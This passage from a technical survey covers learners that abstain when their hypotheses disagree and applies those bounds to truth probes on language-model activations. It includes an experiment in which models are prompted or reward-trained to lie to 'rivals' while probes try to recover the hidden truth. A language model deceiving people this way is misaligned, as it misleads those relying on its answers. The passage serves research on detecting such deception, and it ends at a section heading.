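Setting p = T^(−μ), with μ between 0 and 1, gives mistakes of order T^μ and excess abstentions of order T^(1−μ), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on N. For T = 1,000,000 questions, μ = 1/2 gives 1,000 of each, while μ = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 excess abstentions.

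No learner can improve on these rates, even if the questions are random. Suppose one classifier abstains on a certain question and another answers yes. If yes is always correct, the learner should answer. If yes is wrong one time in a thousand, the benchmark abstains. The learner can distinguish the two cases only by abstaining about a thousand times. Gangrade and colleagues prove that a learner that averages 1,000 excess abstentions over a million questions in the first case must average at least 134 mistakes in the second.

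In experiments on images and gas-sensor readings, all 600 classifiers made errors, so the learner discarded only those whose observed errors exceeded a set level. It abstained less often, or only slightly more often, than the classifier with the fewest mistakes.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves a similar lower limit for a mix of random and adversarial questions. Some of its guarantees also hold under the opposite feedback rule, where the learner sees the correct answer only when it predicts. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) instead sets a limit on the error rate and minimises the number of labels requested.

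### A price for each error

Instead of limiting the number of mistakes, one can give each mistake a price. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this for tests of language models, with a confidence threshold t stated in the instructions. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is correct with probability q, its expected score is

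q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q exceeds t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

Jiang asks how much abstention improves the score when the learner has n random labelled examples and some hypothesis in the class is correct. Relative to a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t) points, which is the missed point plus the penalty. At t = 0.9, an error loses 10 points. The gain from abstention is the ratio of the average loss of the best learner that always answers to that of the best learner that may abstain, each measured on the distribution and correct hypothesis that are worst for it.

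Abstaining brings no gain when t is at most 0.5, because a learner that is about to abstain can toss a coin to answer yes or no instead. It is wrong half the time, so its expected penalty is half of 1/(1 − t), which is no more than the penalty of 1 for abstaining. At higher thresholds, the same substitution multiplies the penalty for each abstention by 1/(2(1 − t)), so a learner that always answers need not do worse by more than that factor. The factor is 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9.

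How much of this possible gain a class achieves depends on what Jiang calls its panel systems. Each system starts from a set of questions, the patterns of answers that the class allows on them, and one pattern chosen as the centre. It consists of two layers of allowed patterns. Patterns in the lower layer differ from the centre on j − 1 questions, and those in the upper layer differ on j. Each lower pattern must be one answer away from at least a of the upper patterns, and each upper pattern must be one answer away from at least b of the lower ones. The system's value is the smaller of a and λb, where λ = t/(1 − t) is the penalty. If π is the largest value of any system on n + 1 or fewer questions, then for t above 0.5 the best learner's average loss lies between π/(4e(n + 1)) and 4π/(n + 1).

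For example, consider intervals on a line with 20 points, and let the centre be the pattern that answers no at every point. The lower layer contains only the centre, and the upper layer contains the 20 patterns with a single yes, each of which a short interval can produce. Here a = 20 and b = 1, so at t = 0.9 the value is the smaller of 20 and 9, which is 9.

Suppose that these 21 patterns are the only ones possible. We hide one label at a time, show the learner the other 19, and add up its penalties over all 20 rounds. When the visible labels are all no, the hidden one could be either. Always answering no in these rounds gives a total penalty of 0 if the centre is correct and 10 if there is a yes somewhere. Always abstaining gives 20 if the centre is correct and 1 otherwise. The learner does best by mixing the two at random, which limits its expected penalty to 6.9 in either case. A learner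 that can't abstain does best by occasionally guessing yes, with an expected penalty of 9.5. Abstention therefore reduces the penalty by a factor of only 1.4, and with 1,000 points the reduction would be less than 1%.

For thresholds, no panel system has a value above 2, the star number, however high the penalty. The loss of a learner that always answers grows in proportion to 1/(1 − t), while abstaining keeps the loss bounded. The gain from abstaining is therefore of order 1/(1 − t).

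Once the sample is large enough, the gain stays below a constant, however high the penalty, for intervals and for half-spaces in two or more dimensions (the regions that linear classifiers mark as yes). Monotone conjunctions fall in between, with a gain of order log(1/(1 − t)). Panel systems of high value need many different patterns, and n features allow only 2ⁿ monotone conjunctions.

The VC dimension describes the rate for each class when t is at most 0.5, and the star number describes it when errors are forbidden. For thresholds in between, Jiang proves that no single number independent of the sample size can describe the rate for all classes within the same constant factors at every t.

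### The gain at a threshold of 0.9

These growth rates give little information about the exact gain at t = 0.9, where no class can gain more than a factor of 5 but Jiang's general upper and lower bounds on the cost differ by a factor of about 43. Jiang has sharper results for some classes. If the class contains every possible pattern of answers, the labels seen so far give no information about a new question, and the gain is exactly 5 for every sample size. If a ring is in at most one of 1,000 drawers, the gain is below 2 with nine or more examples.

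In the ring example, the unanimity rule does much worse than a learner that accepts errors. With 999 examples and the least favourable distribution, the rule's average penalty is at least 18%. A learner that answers "no ring" for every unopened drawer has an average penalty of at most 0.37%, even at 10 points per error.

With a short list of hypotheses, accepting errors can't help nearly as much. A list of up to ten hypotheses has a star number of at most 9, which is no more than the penalty at t = 0.9. A star set is also a panel system, with a equal to the number of questions in the set and b = 1, so its value here is the full star number, and no panel system has a higher value. For such a list, once the sample is at least as large as the star number, the unanimity rule guarantees an average loss within a factor of about 11 of the lowest any learner can guarantee.

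## Inputs unlike the labelled examples

If the class contains a correct hypothesis and the labels are correct, the unanimity rule makes no errors on any question. Apart from the KWIK bound, most limits on how often it abstains assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which is often false. For instance, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 has no training examples of COVID-19.

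Thresholds on [0, 1] show how far the two guarantees can differ. Suppose the true cut is at 0.6, and the learner has seen 0.5 labelled no and 0.7 labelled yes. A uniform random question falls into the gap between them with probability 0.2, and the gap shrinks as more labels arrive. An adversary can instead ask about the middle of the gap every time. The learner abstains, and the label halves the gap. As in KWIK learning, this can go on forever. After twenty such questions, however, the gap is less than one five-millionth wide, so the learner would almost never abstain on a random question, and it has made no mistakes. If the adversary had placed the cut unpredictably, a learner that had to answer could only guess each time.

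### Seeing the questions in advance

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any test questions, but lets the learner see them without labels before it decides which to answer. The labelled examples are random draws from a distribution P. The learner should make few errors on the test questions and reject few questions drawn from P. There can be no fixed limit on how many test questions it rejects, because an adversary may have chosen only unanswerable ones.

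Intervals show why the unlabelled test questions help. As long as every label is no, the unanimity rule abstains on every new question. A learner that sees the test questions can instead abstain on those in any gap between neighbouring examples that contains more than k test questions, and answer no elsewhere. It makes at most k mistakes, because the whole interval must lie in one gap.

For other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues give an algorithm called Rejectron:

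1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test questions, counting only questions not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every question on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2.
4. If there is none, answer the remaining questions with h.

If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test questions when the algorithm stopped, the correct classifier would meet the condition in step 2, so the algorithm would have continued. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test questions, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a labelled example, so with enough of these examples, it rejects few other questions from P.

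With n labelled examples, n test questions and a class of VC dimension d, both rates are of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. For intervals, with a million labelled examples and a million test questions, the theorem bounds errors at 3.1% of test questions and rejections at 1.5% of questions from P, with a 1% risk that these bounds fail. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) for every class, even with unlimited unlabelled questions. They also tested a variant that needs no labels to decide what to reject. When trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals, it rejected mostly capitals.

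In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) instead assign a fixed penalty of c to each abstention and 1 to each error. Their learner chooses when to abstain by minimising the largest total penalty it could receive under any surviving hypothesis. Suppose a ring may be in any one of 100 unopened drawers, or in none, and the penalty for each abstention is 0.1. Abstaining on all 100 drawers gives a total penalty of 10, while answering "no ring" for all of them gives at most 1, so the learner answers "no ring" for every drawer.

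Their bound on the average penalty per question is

c·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n

where Q is the distribution of the test questions. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of questions. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose P matches Q except that it leaves out a tenth of Q's questions. With c = 0.1, intervals and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.016. The learner pays for about as many abstentions as if someone had told it which questions P leaves out.

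### Random questions mixed with adversarial ones

A learner often has to respond to each question as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of random questions into which an adversary may insert any number of its own. The learner is never told which questions were inserted, but it sees the correct answer after every question. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only on a random question. Abstaining on an inserted question carries no penalty, for the same reason that a doctor is right to decline to diagnose symptoms outside her knowledge.

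For thresholds, the unanimity rule makes no mistakes here, and on average it abstains on at most about 2·ln T random questions out of T questions in all. The inserted examples have correct labels, so they only remove hypotheses and can't turn an agreed question into a disputed one. The adversary can choose when random questions arrive, but not what they are. The earlier argument about the questions closest to the cut therefore still applies.

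For intervals, where the unanimity rule can abstain on every new question, Goel and colleagues suggest a learner that compares the nearest labelled example on each side of the question. If the two labels match, the learner gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains. For a single interval, with both ends of the range treated as labelled no, this learner makes at most one mistake. The mistake happens when a question between two no's lies inside the interval, and it shows the learner where the interval is. Among the random questions so far, at most four can be the closest to an endpoint on one side or the other. The learner therefore abstains, on average, on fewer than 54 random questions in a million.

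### A learner that knows the distribution

Accepting a few mistakes also works for other classes if the learner knows the distribution of the random questions. Goel and colleagues proved a bound of order d²·log T mistakes and an average of at most 6d abstentions on random questions. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced these bounds to order d·log T mistakes and two abstentions.

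Their learner summarises its remaining uncertainty in one number. For a set of hypotheses V, let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V contains every possible pattern of answers to k fresh random questions. For k = 1 this is the probability of the disagreement region, and for k above d it is zero. The learner's uncertainty, called the potential, is

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V)

where β is a large number, such as T. The potential of an empty set is zero. For each question, the learner does the following:

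1. It computes the potential of the hypotheses in V that answer yes, and of those that answer no.
2. If both potentials exceed three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains.
3. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger potential.
4. If that answer is wrong, it removes the hypotheses that gave it from V.

For thresholds on [0, 1] with uniform random questions and T and β both equal to a million, the potential is 1 + 1,000,000·w when the cut may lie anywhere in a stretch of width w. It starts at 1,000,001. Suppose the first question is 0.3. The hypotheses with cuts up to 0.3 give yes and have a potential of 300,001, while the others give no and have a potential of 700,001, so the learner answers no. If that is wrong, the cut is at most 0.3 and the potential drops to 300,001.

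Each mistake at least halves the stretch, so 20 mistakes bring it below a millionth. Until the stretch is that narrow, the two potentials can't both exceed three quarters of the total, so the learner never abstains. Afterwards, it abstains only inside a stretch where a random question falls with probability below one in a million. Over the million questions, it makes at most 22 mistakes, whatever the adversary asks, and abstains on fewer than one random question on average.

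The general proof also has a part for mistakes and a part for abstentions. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the correct hypothesis always stays in V. Each mistake multiplies the potential by at most 3/4, so there can be at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. When β is a million, this bound is 48 mistakes per unit of VC dimension, or about 197,000 for linear classifiers in 4,096 dimensions.

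To bound abstentions, suppose the hypotheses answering yes to x and those answering no can each produce every pattern of answers on the same k questions. Then V can produce every pattern on those k questions together with x. The potentials of the two groups can therefore add up to much more than Θ(V) only if x extends many such sets. Averaged over random x, the excess is at most Θ(V)/β, because a set of k + 1 questions has β times the weight of a set of k. An abstention requires an excess above Θ(V)/2, so its probability is at most 2/β. With β = T, the average number of abstentions over T random questions is at most two.

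The learner uses labels only after its own mistakes, so the guarantee holds even if abstaining hides the correct answer.

### Learning without the distribution

The problem is much harder for a learner that doesn't know the distribution and has to work from the mixed stream. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some classes of VC dimension 1, the mistakes and charged abstentions of every such learner total at least order √T.

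Their example is a tree in which every node above the bottom has many children. Each hypothesis labels the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom "yes" and all others "no". For a million questions, the adversary divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The questions in a block are drawn at random from 1,000 children of one node on the correct path, and exactly one of these children is also on the path. Each block goes one level deeper than the last. One block, chosen at random, contains the random questions that count, and the adversary inserted the other blocks. The learner can't tell which block counts because they all look alike.

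A learner that answers no to every new child makes a mistake in each block where the child on the path turns up, which is about 632 blocks. Abstentions are penalised in only one block, but a learner that abstains on every new child does so about 632 times in that block. Mixing the two strategies doesn't avoid a penalty of this order. A learner given the distribution could identify the block where abstentions are penalised, answer no throughout it, and abstain everywhere else without penalty, making at most one mistake.

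Goel and colleagues had already come within a logarithmic factor of √T for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gives the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its questions in advance. The method considers every small set of past questions that might all be random, runs a separate learner for each set, and combines their answers. Balancing mistakes and abstentions gives totals of order T^(3/4), about 32,000 for a million questions. Edelman and Goel achieve T^(2/3), or 10,000, for linear classifiers in the plane, even if the adversary reacts to the learner.

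Blanchard and colleagues prove an upper bound of √(dT) for every class of finite VC dimension when the questions are fixed in advance, and a matching lower bound. Their learner can't estimate the probabilities ρₖ from the stream, because an adversary could distort any estimate by inserting many copies of one question. It instead counts the sets of past questions that could be labelled in every possible way if the learner discarded their known labels. Extra copies would lower an average, but they don't lower this count. The learner then applies the same three-quarters test to a weighted version of the count.

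*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption that some hypothesis is correct and compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best hypothesis. The algorithm uses brackets, which are pairs of rules that enclose a hypothesis from below and above. For example, the thresholds at 0.43 and 0.44 form a bracket around a threshold at 0.437. An expert based on this bracket answers no below 0.43, yes from 0.44 up, and abstains in between. Wherever it answers, it agrees with the enclosed hypothesis, so it never makes a mistake that the hypothesis avoids.

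The algorithm works in blocks. At the start of each block after the first, it builds a collection of brackets, each made of two rules that agree on all past questions, so that every hypothesis is inside one of the brackets. Because the two rules agree on all past questions, they agree on the random ones, even though the learner doesn't know which those are. Once there are enough random questions, the two rules are likely to agree on new random questions too. Within the block, the algorithm follows an expert chosen at random and lowers the weight of experts that make mistakes.

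The table gives the order of both totals when they are balanced, ignoring logarithms and the size of the class:

| Result | Hypothesis class | Can the adversary react? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1, rectangles | Yes | √T |
| *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* | Any finite VC dimension | No | T^(3/4) |
| Edelman and Goel | Linear classifiers in the plane | Yes | T^(2/3) |
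| Blanchard and colleagues | Any finite VC dimension | No | √T |
| Montasser, some hypothesis correct | Linear classifiers | Yes | √T |
| Montasser, no hypothesis need be correct | Linear classifiers | Yes | T^(2/3), for mistakes beyond the best hypothesis's |

The size of the hypothesis class matters a great deal for language-model activations. Montasser's abstention bound for linear classifiers in p dimensions includes a term of order p²·log p·(log T)², where T is the number of questions. With 4,096 dimensions and a million questions, this term is about 27 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

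### Asking for help when errors are irreversible

All these learners may make some mistakes, which is unacceptable if one mistake can end the task. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lets the agent consult a mentor and proves that it avoids catastrophe with high probability. The paper notes that access to help is not enough, because the agent also needs a way to decide when to ask. Earlier methods without help relied on other strong assumptions, such as a policy known to be safe from the start, periodic resets, or direct observation of safety costs.

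In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to environments where an action can permanently change which situations the agent can reach. They prove that the agent's regret (its shortfall in reward against a benchmark) and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

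The result assumes that a mentor is available, that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states, and that the standard conditions of online learning hold. Similarity plays part of the role that the hypothesis class plays for the unanimity rule. If two states look alike to the agent but require different actions, applying what it learned in one may be dangerous in the other.

### Labels on easy questions, answers on hard ones

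People can often label easy questions reliably but want a learner's answers to hard ones. If some hypothesis in the class is correct on both kinds of question and the labels on the easy ones are right, the unanimity rule makes no mistakes on the hard ones. If a learner instead picks one surviving hypothesis, a low error rate on easy questions doesn't limit its error rate on hard ones.

The limit on abstentions carries over only as far as the two kinds of question overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for any fixed rule about which questions to reject,

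abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + TV(P, Q)

If a learner abstains on 1% of easy questions and the distance is 0.3, it abstains on at most 31% of hard ones. If the two distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the learner could abstain on every hard question. Another form of the bound is useful when the hard questions also occur among the easy ones, only less often. If none of them is more than five times as common in the hard distribution as in the easy one, the same learner abstains on at most 5% of hard questions.

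This can happen with only two hypotheses. If they agree on every easy question and disagree on every hard one, no number of labels for easy questions will remove either of them. The learner answers all the easy questions but abstains on the hard ones, even though a correct label for a single hard question would remove one hypothesis and let it answer the rest.

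## What the bounds say about a few surviving truth probes

Two hypotheses can agree on every easy question and disagree on every hard one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The goal is a system that notices when its training examples support more than one rule, and asks a person only then.

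Their example is an old story about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to tell them apart by brightness. A learner that kept both rules, one based on the type of tank and one on brightness, would abstain on the first bright photograph of an American tank. That photograph's label would then show which rule the user had meant.

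Taylor and colleagues looked to KWIK learning because it handles questions in any order and, under its premises, makes no serious errors. They thought being right 95% of the time was not enough, since even one error could do great harm in the systems they had in mind. Jessica Taylor, the first author, gave the example of 100 experts who each give a probability that a person will answer yes to a question. The learner answers when the experts who have done well so far roughly agree, and otherwise asks the person. This learner is meant to predict the human answer, whereas a truth probe is meant to track the truth, and the human answer is the main thing it might track instead.

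The proposal named two obstacles: efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple classes, such as small finite ones and linear ones with few dimensions, and one of the hypotheses had to be correct. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same research, gives a reason to doubt that one of the hypotheses will be correct in general, since a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system and the universe is too large to fit.

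A third difficulty is that the learner may ask irrelevant questions. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a system that learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value. The happy people in the examples all have brains, so the system ought to ask whether brains matter. But it might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about differences in elevation, and ask about brains long after the programmers had lost interest. A KWIK bound limits the number of questions, but not their subject. If the limit is seven, irrelevant questions waste little time. But the class of all linear probes leaves thousands of directions open, so Soares's worry applies in full.

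### Why all linear probes are too many

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. For each kind of statement they used between 700 and 1,400 labelled examples, such as "The city of Paris is in France." If a researcher with that many labels kept every linear probe that fits them and applied the unanimity rule, the rule would abstain on every new statement whose activation is linearly independent of the labelled activations (not a weighted sum of them).

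A three-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the activation [1, 0, 0] is labeled true, [1, 1, 0] is labeled false, and the probe has no constant b. A probe with weights [1, −2, c] gives totals of 1 and −1 on these two activations, so it fits both labels for any c. On a new statement with activation [1, 1, 1], its total is c − 1, so it classifies the statement as true if c = 2 and as false if c = 0.

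In general, take n labelled activations x₁ to xₙ and a new one x, all independent of each other. The equations

θ·x₁ = ±1, …, θ·xₙ = ±1, θ·x = ±1

have a solution for every choice of signs as long as n + 1 is at most 4,096. One solution fits all the labels and makes the new statement true, and another fits them all and makes it false. Activations from different texts should rarely be exact weighted sums of one another. Small differences don't help the learner either, because a probe with large enough weights can exploit them.

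With 4,096 independent labelled activations, every new activation is a weighted sum of labelled ones, but its label can still be undetermined. In the three-dimensional example, [2, 1, 0] is the sum of the two labelled activations. Its total is a positive number plus a negative one, which is positive for some surviving probes and negative for others. The difference between the two activations, [0, −1, 0], is true for every surviving probe, because its total is a positive number minus a negative one. The learner can be sure that a statement is true only if its activation can be written as a sum in which no true example has a negative weight and no false example has a positive one. With exactly 4,096 independent labels, there is only one way to write the sum, so every non-zero weight in it must have the right sign.

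Far more labels would eventually help, but guaranteeing a low abstention rate this way would take millions. If activations were spread evenly over a sphere, the disagreement coefficient would be about 160. To guarantee at most 5% abstention through that coefficient, every surviving probe would need an error below about 0.03%. Learning a linear classifier that accurately in 4,096 dimensions takes on the order of 13 million labels.

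Requiring a margin narrows the class of probes. If the researcher keeps only linear probes whose boundary is at least γ from every labelled activation, every surviving probe labels a new activation true when it lies less than γ from a true example, or from any point in the convex hull of the true examples. If the activations have length 1 and γ is 0.1, a single example determines the label of any activation within about six degrees of it. How many new statements fall that close to the labelled ones depends on the model and the topic. These labels are guaranteed to be correct only if the correct probe also has this margin.

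Even with a margin, the class of linear classifiers remains very large. Sayedi and colleagues bound the mistakes of a learner that never abstains and follows the majority of the remaining classifiers, measured by volume. Each mistake removes about half of the volume, but if some classifier is correct with margin γ, some volume always remains. In 4,096 dimensions with γ = 0.1, the bound is about 38,000 mistakes. Useful guarantees for a language model therefore depend on a short list of candidates or on constraints much tighter than this margin.

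### What counts as one candidate

Taylor and colleagues wrote about classifiers in general, so applying the theorems to truth probes is an inference. It is a small one, because the theorems hold for any set of fixed yes/no rules. To describe a fixed rule, a hypothesis has to specify the probe's weights, the cut-off between yes and no, and the layer and token from which the probe reads. The probe's answer also depends on the whole text given to the model, so a question has to include the full prompt.

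In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) compares refitted truth probes with a fixed one. Llama-3.1-8B receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to tell the truth about it to an ally and lie to a rival. Jayabahu worded the instruction to deceive rivals in 14 different ways and, for each wording, trained a new probe on conversations with allies. He also took one probe from a fifteenth wording and applied it unchanged to all 14.

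He scored the probes by the chance that a conversation with bit 1 gets a higher output than one with bit 0, so guessing would score 0.5. On conversations with rivals, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the unchanged probe between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986.

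In the theory's terms, these are two hypotheses that agree on ally conversations and mostly differ on rival ones. If a researcher refits a candidate after each change of prompt, the labels that earlier versions matched are weak evidence about the new one, and the count of abstentions restarts.

The choice of layer matters too. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked the true and false negated statements almost exactly backwards, while probes from the middle layers ranked them well. One probe for each of the model's 32 layers and each of the study's nine kinds of statement would make 288 candidates, even with a single prompt. So researchers have to justify using a short list. Duplicates don't add to the count, because candidates that give the same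 answer to every question are treated as one hypothesis.

### Counts for 8 and 1,024 candidates

Burns expected two to eight candidates and thought that even 1,024 would be manageable. The table shows the theorems' bounds for 8 and 1,024 candidates. Every row assumes that one candidate is correct on every question and that every label is correct.

| Quantity | Further premise | 8 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
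|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | None | 0 | 0 |
| Abstentions, with questions in any order | A label follows every abstention | At most 7 | At most 1,023 |
| Labels needed to find the correct candidate | The researcher can always choose a question that splits the survivors evenly | 3 | 10 |
| Average abstention rate after n random labels | Labelled and later questions are independent draws from one distribution | At most 7/(n + 1) | At most 1,023/(n + 1) |

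The second row is the enumeration bound of Li and colleagues. The third row is Burns's count of bits, which depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose a model stores some facts in three bundles, and each of the eight candidates accepts or rejects each bundle as a whole. One question from each bundle then identifies the correct candidate. But if the correct candidate has seven rivals that each err on a different topic, no question separates more than one rival from the rest. The researcher may then need seven labels, however carefully she chooses the questions.

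Between these extremes, a moderately uneven split still requires few labels. If some question always puts at least a quarter of the survivors on the smaller side, 21 labels are enough for 1,024 candidates. Finding such questions takes no labels, since the researcher can run all the candidates on a large pool of questions and count the answers on each side.

A short list of candidates also makes the labels easier to check. For each eliminated candidate, the researcher can pick one label that contradicts it. With eight candidates, at most seven labels then account for all the eliminations, even if the researcher has collected thousands. Someone who doubts the data can recheck only those labels. If they are right, no error in the other labels has eliminated the correct candidate.

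### Random labels and disputed questions

The last row of the table puts Hanneke and Yang's star number into Jiang's bound. With eight candidates, the star number is at most seven, so the average abstention rate after 100 random labels is at most 6.9%. With 1,024 candidates, the bound is above 100% after 100 labels and falls to 10.2% after 10,000.

A direct calculation improves on both figures. A wrong candidate with error ε survives n random labels with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it survives, it adds at most ε to the abstention rate, so on average it adds at most

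ε·(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is largest at ε = 1/(n + 1), where for large n it is about 0.37/(n + 1). Seven wrong candidates therefore add at most about 2.6/(n + 1), which is 2.6% after 100 labels. With 1,024 candidates and 10,000 labels, the bound is 3.8%. After 100 labels, the candidates that cause the most abstention are those that err on about 1% of questions, because random labels quickly remove candidates that are often wrong, and candidates that are hardly ever wrong cause few disputes.

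A candidate that differs from the correct one on 1% of questions survives n random labels with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Removing seven such candidates with 95% confidence takes 492 labels, and removing 1,023 takes 988. But a single label is enough to remove a candidate if the label is for a question on which it differs from the correct one. When two candidates remain and differ on 1% of questions, the researcher has to run them on about 100 unlabelled questions, on average, to find one on which they differ, and then needs only one label.

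With more candidates, a label for a disputed question removes at least one of them, though perhaps not the one the researcher wants to test. She can test that candidate by looking for a question on which it disagrees with all the others. The label then removes either that candidate or every other one.

In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the required answer are always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals. Labels for ally conversations therefore fit two hypotheses equally well, "the bit is 1" and "the required answer is 1", and adding more of these labels can't rule out either one. Jayabahu trained another model, Gemma-2-9B, with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Probes fitted to its ally conversations scored an average of 0.006 at detecting the true bit in rival conversations and 0.994 at detecting the required answer, because the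 two scores must add up to one.

When he added labelled rival conversations to the training data, the new probes scored 1.000 on held-out rival conversations. They also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two hypotheses. It does show that the model's activations still contained the true bit, but the prompt had stated that bit, so the probes may just have been reading a stored copy. If those two hypotheses had been the only candidates, the unanimity rule would have answered in every ally conversation and abstained in every rival conversation until the first rival label eliminated one hypothesis.

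These counts are a reason to label the questions on which the candidates disagree. A thousand random labels may include very few questions that separate the model's belief from human opinion, while seven labels on disputed questions are enough to narrow eight candidates to one. Choosing questions this way doesn't weaken the guarantee against errors, because that guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling.

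### Probes that may be the wrong way round

So far, an output above 0.5 has meant yes for every candidate. Contrast-consistent search doesn't determine whether high outputs mean yes or no, because if a probe's two outputs add up to one, replacing each output p with 1 − p leaves both of the method's penalties unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore needed the test labels to decide.

If we don't know which of a probe's two outputs means "true", we have to include both the probe and its negation as hypotheses, so eight probes make 16 hypotheses. A probe and its negation disagree on every question, so the unanimity rule abstains on all of them, even easy ones like "Are cats mammals?", before the first label arrives.

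Whatever the question, the first label removes exactly one member of each pair, leaving eight hypotheses to which the earlier counts apply. The learner therefore abstains at most eight times, although the general bound for 16 hypotheses allows 15. With 1,024 probes, it abstains at most 1,024 times. If the researcher can choose questions that split the survivors evenly, the number of labels needed rises from 3 to 4 for eight probes and from 10 to 11 for 1,024, so resolving the unknown direction takes one bit for the whole list.

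How many questions the learner can answer after one label depends on which question was labelled. Suppose there are two probes, one for the model's belief and one for human opinion, and they agree on 90% of questions when both are the right way round. If the first label is for a question they agree on, both survive the right way round, and the learner can answer 90% of questions. If it is for a disputed question and matches the belief, the human-opinion probe survives only in reverse. The reversed probe disagrees with the belief probe on 90% of questions, so the learner abstains on those. The next random label has a 90% chance of removing the reversed probe, leaving only the belief probe.

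An easy question is therefore a good place to start if the learner has to be useful at once, but a disputed one is better for finding the belief with few labels. Either way, the correct hypothesis survives as long as the labels match the belief.

### Candidates that give probabilities

Reading every output above 0.5 as yes throws away information. A probe that gives 0.51 and one that gives 0.99 count as agreeing. KWIK learning can instead require that the candidates' probabilities lie within ε of each other. With two candidates and ε = 0.1, the two rules behave as follows:

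| First probe | Second probe | Yes/no rule | Rule with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.93 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | yes | ⊥ |
| 0.53 | 0.46 | ⊥ | 0.495 |

In the last case, both candidates are close to undecided, and the learner can report that with confidence.

The rule for probabilities also allows the best candidate to be slightly wrong. Li and colleagues' version for two predictors assumes that one of them is always within ε/4 of the correct probability. If the two predictions are within ε of each other, their average is within ε/2 of the better one, and so within 3ε/4 of the correct probability. For a longer list, the midpoint between the highest and lowest predictions works the same way.

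The labels are harder to interpret. A person can label a statement true or false but can't observe that its correct probability is 0.8, so each label is like one toss of a biased coin. Taylor and colleagues note that the correct hypothesis must therefore always be well calibrated: 80% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 must be true. An overconfident model violates this assumption even if a probe reads its belief perfectly, because the labels depend on the facts, not on the model's confidence.

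Noise also raises the number of labels sharply. At ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, discarding one of two candidates took 3,276 labelled disagreements. A simple extension to eight candidates compares every pair, and discards the worse member of a pair after

(8/ε²)·ln(7/δ)

disagreements, which is about 3,950. The 7 covers the comparisons that the correct candidate has to win. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, so the learner may abstain about 111,000 times, compared with seven times when labels are exact. Li and colleagues' own method for many candidates grows more slowly than this. A researcher who needs only yes or no can avoid this cost by cutting each output at 0.5, provided that the labels match the model's belief exactly, because one label then removes a candidate outright.

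## Whether a true hypothesis is among the candidates

The counts for 8 and 1,024 candidates depend on realizability. For truth probes, this means that one fixed candidate correctly answers every question on which the learner will use the rule, including questions that nobody labels. A candidate that is right 99% of the time doesn't meet this condition. It also isn't enough for every question to have some candidate that gets it right.

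Suppose one probe is always right about geography but wrong about half of all sums, and another is always right about sums but wrong about half of all geography questions. Whenever the two agree, they are right. But if the first question they disagree on is a sum, the learner sees its label and discards the geography probe. The learner then answers everything with the other probe and gets half of the geography questions wrong.

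### Belief and truth

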